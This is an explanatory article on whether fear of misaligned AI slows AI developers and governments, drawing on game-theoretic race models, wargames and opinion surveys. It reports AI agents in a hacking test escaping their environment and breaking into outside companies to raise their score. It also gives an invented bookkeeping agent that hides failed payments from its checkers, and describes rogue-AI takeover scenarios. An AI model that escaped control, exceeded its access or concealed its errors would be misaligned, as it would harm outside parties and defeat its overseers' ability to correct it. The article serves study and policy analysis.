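# Does fear of misaligned AI restrain developers and states? The evidence

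## The question and how evidence could answer it

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing most of its behaviour by hand. During training, a program adjusts itself over an enormous number of small steps until its outputs score well, and the people who ran the training often cannot explain why the finished system acts as it does. AI alignment is the field that tries to make such systems do what their developers intend. Frontier companies, which train models at or near the most capable level, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three employ people to work on alignment. Some of these employees think that failure could end with humans permanently losing control of advanced AI. They disagree, as outsiders do, about how this fear affects the pace of AI development.

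In September 2026 leaders of two frontier companies said publicly that they feared losing control of AI, and both companies went on building it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI published the essay alongside a progress report on automating its own research. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August experiments per OpenAI researcher had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. About a week after Pachocki's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and listed losing control of AI systems first among the risks. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

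### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or uses means that its developers did not intend, which requires neither malice nor consciousness. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents taking one of its hacking tests had escaped a locked environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, all to get a higher score (Axios 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026) explains how such behaviour arises in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error for reward. The reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and capable systems often find ways to collect it that nobody intended. Many different goals can also produce the same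 good behaviour in training, so developers may learn which one they have instilled only when the system meets a situation that training did not cover.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. A misaligned system that someone can still switch off is faulty, perhaps seriously, but people remain in charge of it. An example of loss of control is a program that earns money, buys its own computing power and spreads across networks, beyond anyone's reach. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described such "self-sovereign" agents in an essay quoted by Axios (2026) in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

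Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system that is working as designed. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a very capable system for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. If the system complies, it has done what its user wanted.

Pachocki expects the line between misuse and misalignment to blur, because an agent trained and told to do harm is likely to go further than its operator meant. The line still matters for the evidence, since a company that holds back a model because criminals might hack with it has shown fear of criminals, not of misaligned AI. Fear of rivals is a separate motive. Axios reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That worry about China can push a government forward whether or not anyone in it thinks about misalignment.

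### Three claims from one sentence

Fear of misaligned AI could lead a developer to slow down, speed up or change nothing. Suppose the head of a frontier company warns the board that the AI they are building could escape their control. The board might delay the next training run until the engineers know how to contain the result. It might instead double the budget to get there before a less careful rival that is six months behind. Or it might record the warning and approve the existing schedule.

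Each board illustrates a general claim:

- The restraint claim: fear of misalignment makes developers or states build or release AI more slowly than they otherwise would.
- The spur claim: the same fear makes them build faster, so that a less careful rival does not get there first.
- The no-effect claim: the fear changes what they say, and leaves the speed of building alone.

Pachocki's essay offers some support for all three claims. Pachocki promises that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which is restraint, or at least an offer of it. The strongest argument Pachocki sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against the dangers of other AI, which is close to the spur claim. The essay could also support the claim that fear changes nothing, because OpenAI still directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, meaning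 AI that builds its own successors. Pachocki believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier, but doubts that a great acceleration is the right choice for the research community as a whole.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) develops the restraint claim for states. It argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when control is most likely to fail. The assumption that makes a race seem necessary therefore makes it seem ruinous too. The paper concludes that states that understood this would find mutual restraint both preferable and achievable. This argument assumes rational, well-informed states, and evidence is needed to show whether real states reason this way.

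All three claims compare the observed pace with the pace that would have held without the fear, which nobody can observe. A company may therefore restrain itself and still move faster every year. It may also delay a product while training the product's successor at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a mathematical study of two competing firms, stress the gap between what a company has released and what it is running internally. Different claims may also hold for different actors. The fear might stop one laboratory and hurry another, and its effect on the race as a whole would then depend on which was ahead.

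### Why the answer matters for alignment work

If fear of misalignment restrains developers and states, then making AI reliably obedient removes that restraint. Wei Dai made this argument most directly in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Some safety problems are "legible", meaning that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand them. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a legible problem remains unsolved. Solving it therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the problems that leaders haven't noticed. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or possibly negative value.

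Nielsen reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, that alignment work makes AI a better product. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model towards answers people prefer. It made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots and contributed to one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history. Nielsen argues that it therefore helped start the present race. *The Alignment Trap*, another LessWrong post, similarly argues that more controllable systems are more commercially viable and so attract more investment.

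These two arguments depend on different facts. Dai's requires leaders who would actually wait. Nielsen's would hold even if no developer had ever worried about misalignment, because customers dislike rude and unreliable software. Evidence that fear has no effect on developers would therefore refute Dai's argument but not Nielsen's.

Readers of Dai's post disputed this point. One doubted its premise, which the reader called "the halt assumption", because alignment problems plainly remain unsolved and the people with the power to halt development are not halting it. The reader's example was Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another reader expected competitive pressure to force deployment even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. A commenter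 on *The Alignment Trap* thought that at least one company will increase capabilities about as fast as it can regardless, so research on better methods of control is close to a pure gain in safety.

The spur claim has a hopeful implication that neither side of that exchange discusses. A developer who hurries because rivals might lose control of their AI has less reason to hurry once everyone has dependable methods of control. Other motives for racing, such as profit and power, would remain.

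*Want to win the AGI race?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the ability to align artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) could well be the "binding constraint" on deploying it. The post advises anyone who wants to beat China to solve alignment.

If fear of misaligned AI restrains developers and states, losing that restraint would leave the world with less time and perhaps less vigilance. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success at alignment could make governments and companies complacent, as decades without nuclear war have made people complacent about nuclear deterrence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think methods that avoid this are possible in principle.

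The model in Fudenberg and Koh suggests that the brake argument is too simple even on its own terms. In the model, both firms lose all future profit if disaster strikes. Lowering the risk of disaster favours racing, as Dai would expect. But faster progress in safety favours restraint, because a firm that stays within the safe level can then still grow quickly. Alignment research could plausibly make reckless systems less deadly or raise the level at which systems are safe, and its effect on the race would depend on how much it did of each.

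### Four tests

Statements of fear cannot settle which claim is right, since all three allow for them. What people did is better evidence, provided that someone checks why they did it. Four questions help:

1. Did the actor name misalignment as the reason?
2. Did the actor bear a cost?
3. Did the act follow the fear in time, with no better explanation, such as liability, public image or a technical delay?
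4. Did the caution last once rivals pressed on?

The question about reasons is needed because "safety" covers nearly everything, from bioweapons to rude chatbots. A reason recorded at the time is stronger evidence than one given afterwards. Sacrifice distinguishes caution from talk, but a company may also make sacrifices for good publicity, so timing and other explanations need checking too. The question about rivals is the hardest to satisfy and probably the most informative, because whether fear restrains anyone matters mainly in a race, and caution that ends when a competitor moves has not slowed the race much.

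The same questions, slightly changed, apply to the spur claim. Did the actor name a rival's carelessness about misalignment as its reason for going faster, and did it spend more or cut a schedule as a result? Did it start hurrying when that fear arose, and stop when the rival dropped out or became careful? If it kept hurrying after the stated reason was gone, it had some other reason, at least by then. The no-effect claim is harder to test. Acts of caution that fail the four questions lend it some support, but each failure shows only that the case is poor evidence of restraint.

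An invented company, Tallis, plans to release a bookkeeping agent on 1 March. In early February its testers find that the agent hides failed payments from the people who check its work. On 12 February the chief executive postpones the release to 1 June, saying that nobody at Tallis understands why the agent hides its mistakes. Two large customers cancel in March. A rival launches a similar product on 10 May, and Tallis releases its own on 17 May, having reduced the concealment but not explained it. A year later a former engineer reveals that the servers the agent needed were never going to arrive before 1 May.

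Tallis named misalignment as its reason at the time. It lost money when customers left in March, but it had no servers to run the agent on then, so it would have lost them anyway. The postponement came within days of the discovery, but the lack of servers accounts for the whole delay up to 1 May. Tallis abandoned its caution a week after the competing launch, releasing the agent two weeks before the promised date. Fear of misalignment can therefore explain at most 16 of the 77 days by which the agent was late. If Tallis spent those days training its next model, it delayed a release without slowing development. On 13 February, when only the announcement was available, the same case would have looked like strong support for the restraint claim.

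### The selection problem

Real cases rarely come with a former engineer willing to talk, and the ones that become public are not a representative sample. They make restraint look rarer than it is, because a team that drops a worrying line of research usually just starts on something else without announcing it. Some scientists did publicly abandon their work towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Nielsen recounts that they joined in an article in *Science* to explain the danger. If they had let their projects lapse quietly, the episode would be missing from any list of restraint.

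A company's warning about AI can also serve as advertising. When Amodei called for pacing, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, was preparing to sell shares to the public and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote more bluntly that Anthropic already has a marketing department and "It is called 'existential risk.'" Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made a related charge in Axios' report, that technology companies say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments have yet to require. An interest in sounding cautious does not prove that the caution is false, since a person can believe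 a warning and profit from it. But the warning alone is weak evidence, and what the speaker gives up to act on it matters more when the speaker has something to sell.

Selection also distorts the evidence, because people whom the fear stops altogether do not join frontier companies, or they leave. Nielsen observes that many prominent people who worry about the extreme risks have given up fortunes they could have made building the technology, and that those who work on safety inside the large companies tend to hold commercially acceptable beliefs. The companies' conduct therefore mostly shows how the fear affects people it did not drive away. The fear could strongly restrain individuals and still hardly affect what the companies do, particularly if less worried people took their places.

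## What models of technology races predict

Formal models of races avoid the selection problem because they need no record of past conduct. The modeller assumes what the competitors want and what they can do, then works out which choice is best for each. The result shows how fear of catastrophe would affect a calculating actor under those assumptions. Company heads and governments may calculate differently or may not calculate at all.

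### A worked example

The following game is an illustration with invented numbers. Two rivals are building advanced AI, and each chooses to go slow or fast. If only one goes fast, it wins. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. Each rival values its own win at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and the other's win at b, which is between 0 and 1. The lower b is, the more a rival minds losing, and when b is near 0 it considers losing almost as bad as catastrophe. A fast builder's AI ends in catastrophe with probability p, and a slow builder's never does.

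If the rival goes slow, going slow too gives an even chance of 1 or b, worth (1 + b)/2 on average. Going fast makes victory certain but adds the risk, so it is worth 1 − p. Going fast is therefore better only if p is below (1 − b)/2.

Suppose instead that the rival goes fast. Going slow then means that the rival wins and its AI may still cause a catastrophe, so going slow is worth (1 − p)b. Going fast makes the odds even again and is worth (1 − p)(1 + b)/2. The risk of catastrophe reduces both values by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Going fast is better whenever b and p are both below 1.

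With b at 0.8, the threshold for p is 0.1. These are one rival's payoffs on either side of it:

| Choices | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fast against a slow rival | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Both fast | 0.855 | 0.72 |
| Slow against a fast rival | 0.76 | 0.64 |

At p = 0.05 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each rival does better by going fast whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both went slow. At p = 0.2 it is a stag hunt, which some authors call a trust dilemma or a coordination game. Each rival now does better by matching the other's speed. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, but can each catch a rabbit alone.

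In this game, greater fear therefore makes it stable for rivals to go slow together if they trust each other, and the more they fear, the less trust they need. It never makes an actor slow down alone. At p = 0.11, just past the threshold, going slow is worthwhile only for an actor at least about 90% sure that its rival will do the same. The required confidence falls to 44% at p = 0.2 and 11% at p = 0.5.

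So far the model has assumed that any slow builder is safe. Now suppose one actor believes its rival's AI would fail with probability r even at the slow pace, while its own would not. Going slow together becomes less attractive to that actor, because the rival wins half the time and may then cause a catastrophe. The threshold for p becomes 1/2 − (1 − r)b/2. With b at 0.8, it rises from 0.1 at r = 0 to 0.3 at r = 0.5. An actor that puts p, the risk from its own haste, at 0.2 would therefore match a slow rival at r = 0 but go fast at r = 0.5. This is the simplest form of the spur claim, in which an actor accepts a one in five chance of causing the catastrophe itself because it fears the rival's AI.

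Fear of a rival's carelessness can make an actor go fast even without greed or hostility. An actor with b = 1, who does not care who wins as long as nobody causes a catastrophe, still goes fast against a slow rival if p is below r/2. Hostility weakens the effect. At b = 0.2, raising r from 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold only from 0.4 to 0.45, because an actor that already dreads its rival's victory loses little more if the rival's AI also fails. This fear should therefore matter most between competitors who would otherwise accept each other's success, such as two companies in the same city. If each believes the other is more careless, both go fast, even though at least one of them is wrong.

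### Enmity and corner-cutting

In earlier models, competitors choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, each of which has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model defines enmity as how much a team minds another team's success. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

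The risk of disaster rises with enmity between teams and usually with the number of teams, and it falls when skill matters more than corner-cutting. Suppose skill varies over the same range as safety, and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. The paper's formulas then give two teams at maximum enmity a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams an 80% chance. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, their chance of disaster falls to zero.

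The result on enmity also applies to fear. The model depends on how bad losing is compared with disaster, so a team that comes to fear disaster more, but losing no more than before, acts as if its enmity had fallen. Read this way, the paper supports the claim that fear restrains developers, although its title suggests otherwise. However, the model leaves out r, because it assumes that every team thinks disaster equally likely at a given level of safety, whoever is building.

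*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between states, adds the choice of when to deploy. In each period, two states can deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it can build or a weaker, safer one. A disaster hurts both states more than losing the race would.

Making the powerful version safer can raise the overall danger. In one of the paper's examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, both hold off while one is behind, and if it catches up they use only the weaker version. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore remove this caution and make an eventual disaster more likely. Wei Dai's argument about legible safety problems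 relies on the same mechanism. In the model, the effect is less likely where enmity is high, because states are more likely to be deploying the dangerous version already, and safety research then only reduces the danger.

In the same model, the race becomes dangerous in two situations. In the first, a laggard that hates losing and is still close enough to win will gamble on technology it barely understands, though it may become more careful once it catches up. In the second, a leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. When Stafford and colleagues changed the model so that a disaster harmed only the state responsible, the leader no longer had this reason to deploy early. The leader has it only if a rival's disaster would harm everyone, as people who fear misaligned AI believe it would.

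### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues find that the race in their model becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own or each other's skill, and conclude that "we'd be better off not knowing". If each of the two bitter enemies learns its own skill, or both teams' skill, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds. A team that discovers it is only just ahead has a new reason to cut corners on safety.

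The opposite happens in the model by Fudenberg and Koh, where two firms keep adjusting their speed and can react to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high they can settle into keeping pace with safety knowledge, and racing for ever is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can be stable, so firms can get stuck in the worse one, racing. In one such case, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, and even that small loss is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing.

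In this model, each firm holds back because cheating would restart the race, but that threat deters a firm only if its rival can detect the cheating. A firm that can hide its internal models until release can build a lead before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, restraint then survives only if the delay before release is short. Restraint can survive a delay of any length if the danger is high, but not even a short one if the danger is low.

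The two results differ because the teams choose once and can't respond to each other, while the firms meet repeatedly. Both can use what they know to judge how much risk they need to take, but the firms can also use it to catch each other cheating. AI companies release models every few months, so their position seems closer to that of the firms, at least until one of them believes that the next model will decide the race.

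### Recent models of states

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, finds the same turning point as the worked example. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. Accelerating improves a country's chance of arriving first, but if either country does it, both suffer a shared harm. As long as the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds that harm, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Once the harm is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. In a version with many rounds, restraint is easier to sustain when artificial general intelligence looks unlikely to arrive in the next round and the slower programme brings large benefits in the meantime. If the expected gain still outweighs the harm, restraint would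 get harder as artificial general intelligence came nearer.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, models a race in which both sides can stop altogether. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to turn the game into a stag hunt. How much each side hates losing does not affect that threshold, because neither side loses if neither builds. It does matter in the worked example, where one side still wins even if both go slowly. Bitter rivals might therefore find a full halt easier to sustain than an agreed slowdown, provided each could check on the other.

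*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also compares racing with pausing. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and varies how bad the catastrophe would be relative to the benefit of winning safely. One case is a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched enemies who are fairly sure what building superintelligence requires. By the paper's formulas, both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Greater doubt about whether superintelligence can be built at all lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. If one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

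Pausing alone has no benefit in the worked example, because the slower builder always loses. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses alone still has some chance of winning, about 18% in the case above, and if it wins, it wins safely. Its restraint therefore lowers the danger even when its rival doesn't hold back. Much of the disagreement between race models is about whether one side's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely if the other side continues.

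### The Manhattan Trap and the best reply to it

Besides loss of control, *The Manhattan Trap* gives two reasons why a race to superintelligence would defeat itself: war and the concentration of power. Advocates of a race must assume that the first owner of superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival, and both dangers follow from these assumptions.

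AI that could defeat any army would also threaten a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the rival would have reason to attack the project building it before it finished. A state could race without much risk of war only if its rivals failed to see what superintelligence means, didn't know about the project, or expected to win. In the first case there is nobody to race against, in the second the data centres are too large to hide, and the third implies a close race with no time to spare for safety. Even if nobody attacked the project and its AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government, so an American project might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

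Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. On these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is even 11% confident that its rival will, so Katzke and Futerman think inspection could work even if it were far from perfect. But the conclusion depends on the payoffs, which are invented. Also, only one of the three dangers concerns misalignment, so states that held back for these reasons might do so mainly from fear of war.

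Katzke and Futerman acknowledge a case that is awkward for their argument. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. The United States would then go ahead. They reply that it would stop if it believed China would stop too. In this example, it would have to put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, and greater fear of misalignment would not lower that estimate unless China shared the fear.

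*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) offers the best reply, arguing that the size of the catastrophe deters no one once a race is under way. Tan compares the payoff from deploying first with the payoff from letting a rival do so. A misaligned AI ruins both sides equally, whoever deployed it, so the expected loss cancels out of the comparison and only the prize affects the choice. Nuclear deterrence is different, in Tan's account, because a state that refrains from striking first avoids the war, whereas a state that refrains in an AI race gets the same catastrophe from someone else. Tan describes a "suicide region" in which actors deploy although they expect to be worse off than if nobody had, and this region widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Smaller disasters along the way would not stop the race either, because the winner would still take everything.

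This is the right-hand side of a stag hunt, where the rival is already going fast, and where the danger also cancelled out in the worked example. Tan argues that the United States and China are now in this position, and that models such as the one by Abraham and colleagues describe an earlier stage, when restraint was still a choice. The argument is weakest where it assumes that if one side waits, the other deploys at once with the same odds of failure. In Tan's own model, those odds fall with time spent on safety research, so a delay that also slowed the rival would reduce the danger for both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which would mean that a rival's speed is partly a response to one's own. The cancellation argument is convincing for the last days before a deployment that nobody can prevent, but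 much less so for the years in which each side is watching the other and deciding how fast to build.

Tan then lets each side believe that its own AI is the safer one. This belief creates a "saviour premium", an extra reason to deploy first, equal to the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two AIs' chances of working safely. Suppose an actor gives its own AI an 80% chance of working safely and its rival's 60%. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, the premium adds 20 to the value of deploying first. If it would do 1,000, the premium adds 200. Greater fear of catastrophe therefore gives an actor more reason to hurry if it believes its own AI is safer.

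### The numbers inside decision-makers' heads

The predictions depend on what real decision-makers believe the values of p, b and r to be, and none of these models can supply that information. Roussel and colleagues take their 15% partly from surveys of AI researchers, who do not decide whether a country races. They infer from open letters, opinion polls and government summits that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, but all of these are also consistent with the no-effect claim. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

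According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, AI company heads Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". These figures describe the total risk of takeover, whereas p is only the risk that a builder adds by hurrying. Someone could believe in a 20% chance of takeover and think that haste contributes almost none of it. Even if p were 0.15, mutual slowness would be stable at b = 0.8 but not at b = 0.5.

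The value of b is even harder to determine, since for governments it depends on what officials think a Chinese or American victory would mean. Hardly anyone states a value for r. Company founders have said they would build AI more safely than their competitors, but they would also say this to attract investors. The model by Abraham and colleagues assumes that both countries assess the risks alike, so it leaves out r. Governments are also made up of people with different interests, and a president facing an election in two years may not weigh a catastrophe ten years away as the models assume.

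Observers cannot infer the missing values from watching a race, because actors with very different beliefs can behave the same way. Three actors, each with b at 0.8, might all go fast for different reasons. The first thinks haste adds a 5% risk, which is too little to stop it. The second puts the risk at 20% but gives its rival's AI an even chance of failing. The third also puts the risk at 20% and trusts its rival's engineering, but thinks the rival is probably going fast already. Fear has had no effect on the first and has pushed the second to go fast. The third would slow down if it could be sure its rival would too.

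## What wargames and surveys show

Race models do not show what decision-makers fear or how much they fear it. Wargames and surveys can provide some evidence, because researchers can describe the danger to real people and record what they choose. Most AI wargames are tabletop exercises, in which participants play ministers, officials or company heads while a facilitator tells them how a crisis unfolds.

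### Players who feared AI and players who feared China

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercise closest to the question, which RAND ran six times with players acting as advisers to the US president. The players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. An American company then tells them that it has already achieved AGI and wants the government's support.

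The players' advice depended on what they feared most. Those who stressed safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American work. This pattern fits the restraint claim better than the spur claim. But Predd and colleagues do not say how many players took each side, and the players already held these fears before the game. Someone who already wants to confront China has a reason to play down any danger that would complicate doing so.

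Players also disagreed about how lasting the first builder's advantage would be. Those who expected a large advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even at some risk to stability between the two countries. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the same belief should make states hold back, but these players seem to have drawn the opposite conclusion.

### When the AI has already escaped

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a wargame in which players faced a loss of control over AI. Fifty people took part in four two-hour runs. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and most of the others were analysts at RAND. The scenario began with a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, players learned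 that AI agents beyond anyone's control had carried out the attack and were now taking over factories.

The players' policy towards China depended on whether China or a rogue AI had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They thought a government could not pursue both policies.

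The result suggests that an obvious common enemy could make rivals cooperate, but the facilitators made the enemy unusually obvious by telling players that AI agents were responsible. A real government might spend weeks unsure who was behind the attacks, and players said that the prospect of more attacks would push them towards more aggressive action in the meantime. By their reasoning, a government that wrongly blamed China would make the cooperation it needed much harder to get.

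The cooperation was also about containment. Players discussed isolating data centres and shutting down infected machines, but the facilitators did not give them the option of slowing AI development. RAND designed the exercises to find gaps in the government's plans and capabilities, so its analysts recorded the issues players raised rather than counting votes. They also adjusted the scenario and the options between runs. No group faced the same crisis without the rogue AI, so the exercises don't show how much difference the AI made.

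An exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, came closer to the uncertainty of a real incident. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a scenario that opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company, then added signs of foreign interference. But because the scenario combined the two, a player who called for haste or caution could have been reacting to the AI, the foreign power or both.

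### Longer games, and fear written into the roles

*Intelligence Rising*, which began in 2018, is a longer game in which players represent countries and AI developers racing to build transformative AI. Its three lead facilitators reviewed the games they had run between September 2020 and July 2024. They recalled that races destabilised play, and that international agreements emerged often but were hard to make robust. This fits a stag hunt, in which rivals want to cooperate but doubt each other. However, the evidence is the recollection of people who designed or ran the game, and most of the games took place before AI agents could do much in the real world.

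In two runs of another series, the AI Futures tabletop exercises, the organisers made one government competent and deeply worried about AI. In one run this was the US executive, which led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other it was China, which had much less leverage over the race than the United States. Players acted out the companies and other governments as they expected them to behave, and the AIs won easily. The runs illustrate why it matters which actor is afraid, but two games are weak evidence. They also cannot show whether fear arises or leads to restraint, because the organisers told those governments' players to be afraid.

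### What officials usually rehearse

Officials play many AI wargames, but often to prepare for dangers other than misaligned AI. Girven, writing for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, counted 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of play. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants dealt with the misuse of AI in biology. At Sunnylands, a retreat in California, officials from six US agencies joined congressional staff and leaders of AI laboratories for a "cyber surprise" exercise in May 2026. In July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives practised outwitting China by playing against an AI agent that stood in for Beijing. According to *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International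 Studies in Washington, the agent's developers had trained it on more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

One exercise dealt with misuse but is still relevant to whether governments would restrain their own developers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played a cabinet. Criminals were using a model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting political and economic damage. The officials also had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on the developer's account of the risk. Both obstacles would probably remain if the danger were misalignment, and the second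 might be worse, since criminal attacks at least leave victims who can report them.

Players in all these exercises can recommend a slowdown without losing an election, an investor or a war, and a confrontation without getting anyone killed. Their choices are therefore better evidence of which arguments occur to experienced people than of what those people would do if the stakes were real.

### Experiments that change the message

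A survey experiment can isolate the effect of fear by giving randomly chosen groups different messages and asking everyone the same questions. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey report published in 2019, tested three messages on the American public. One group read a short article arguing that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Another read an article that quoted Elon Musk on the risk of an arms race leading to catastrophic war. A third read an article with the same warning, but with a quote from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. A control group read no article.

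Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed opinions. Among its readers, agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27%. The appeal to national competition had little effect, perhaps because all respondents, including the control group, had already read that an arms race was beginning. The Hawking article contained the same warning of war as the Musk article but had no clear effect, which makes the Musk result harder to interpret. Readers may have responded to Musk himself or to some detail of the wording, or the effect may not replicate. None of the articles was about losing control of AI.

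Many respondents also saw no conflict between racing and cooperating. Their answers on military investment and on cooperation with China were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), and 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more investment. On average, respondents put the chance of US–Chinese cooperation on making AI share human values at 48%, the highest for any of the five issues in the survey.

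Bingaman and colleagues (2021) tested a message closer to the fear of losing control. They told some respondents, in a single sentence, that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of that group, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who saw no message and 59% of those who read a hopeful one. In May 2024, other researchers gave mock news articles of about 400 words to some of their 3,165 American respondents and found that framing had a powerful influence on opinion. But their negative article was about harm to jobs, health care, public safety and education.

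These experiments compared dangers with benefits, or war with national advantage. None of them tested the spur claim, which would require telling participants that a careless rival was about to build an AI it could not control.

### What the public wants

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too fast". AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, conducted the poll.

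The share of people who think AI is developing too fast may have risen less since 2023 than it seems. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 48.9% of Americans held this view in 2023, but 18.6% answered "not sure". Excluding the unsure respondents raises the 2023 figure to 60%. In the same survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development.

Fear of losing control is probably one reason for these answers, but the polls cannot show how important it is, because people may answer "too fast" out of fear of either extinction or unemployment. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), and slightly under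 half said it of competing with China.

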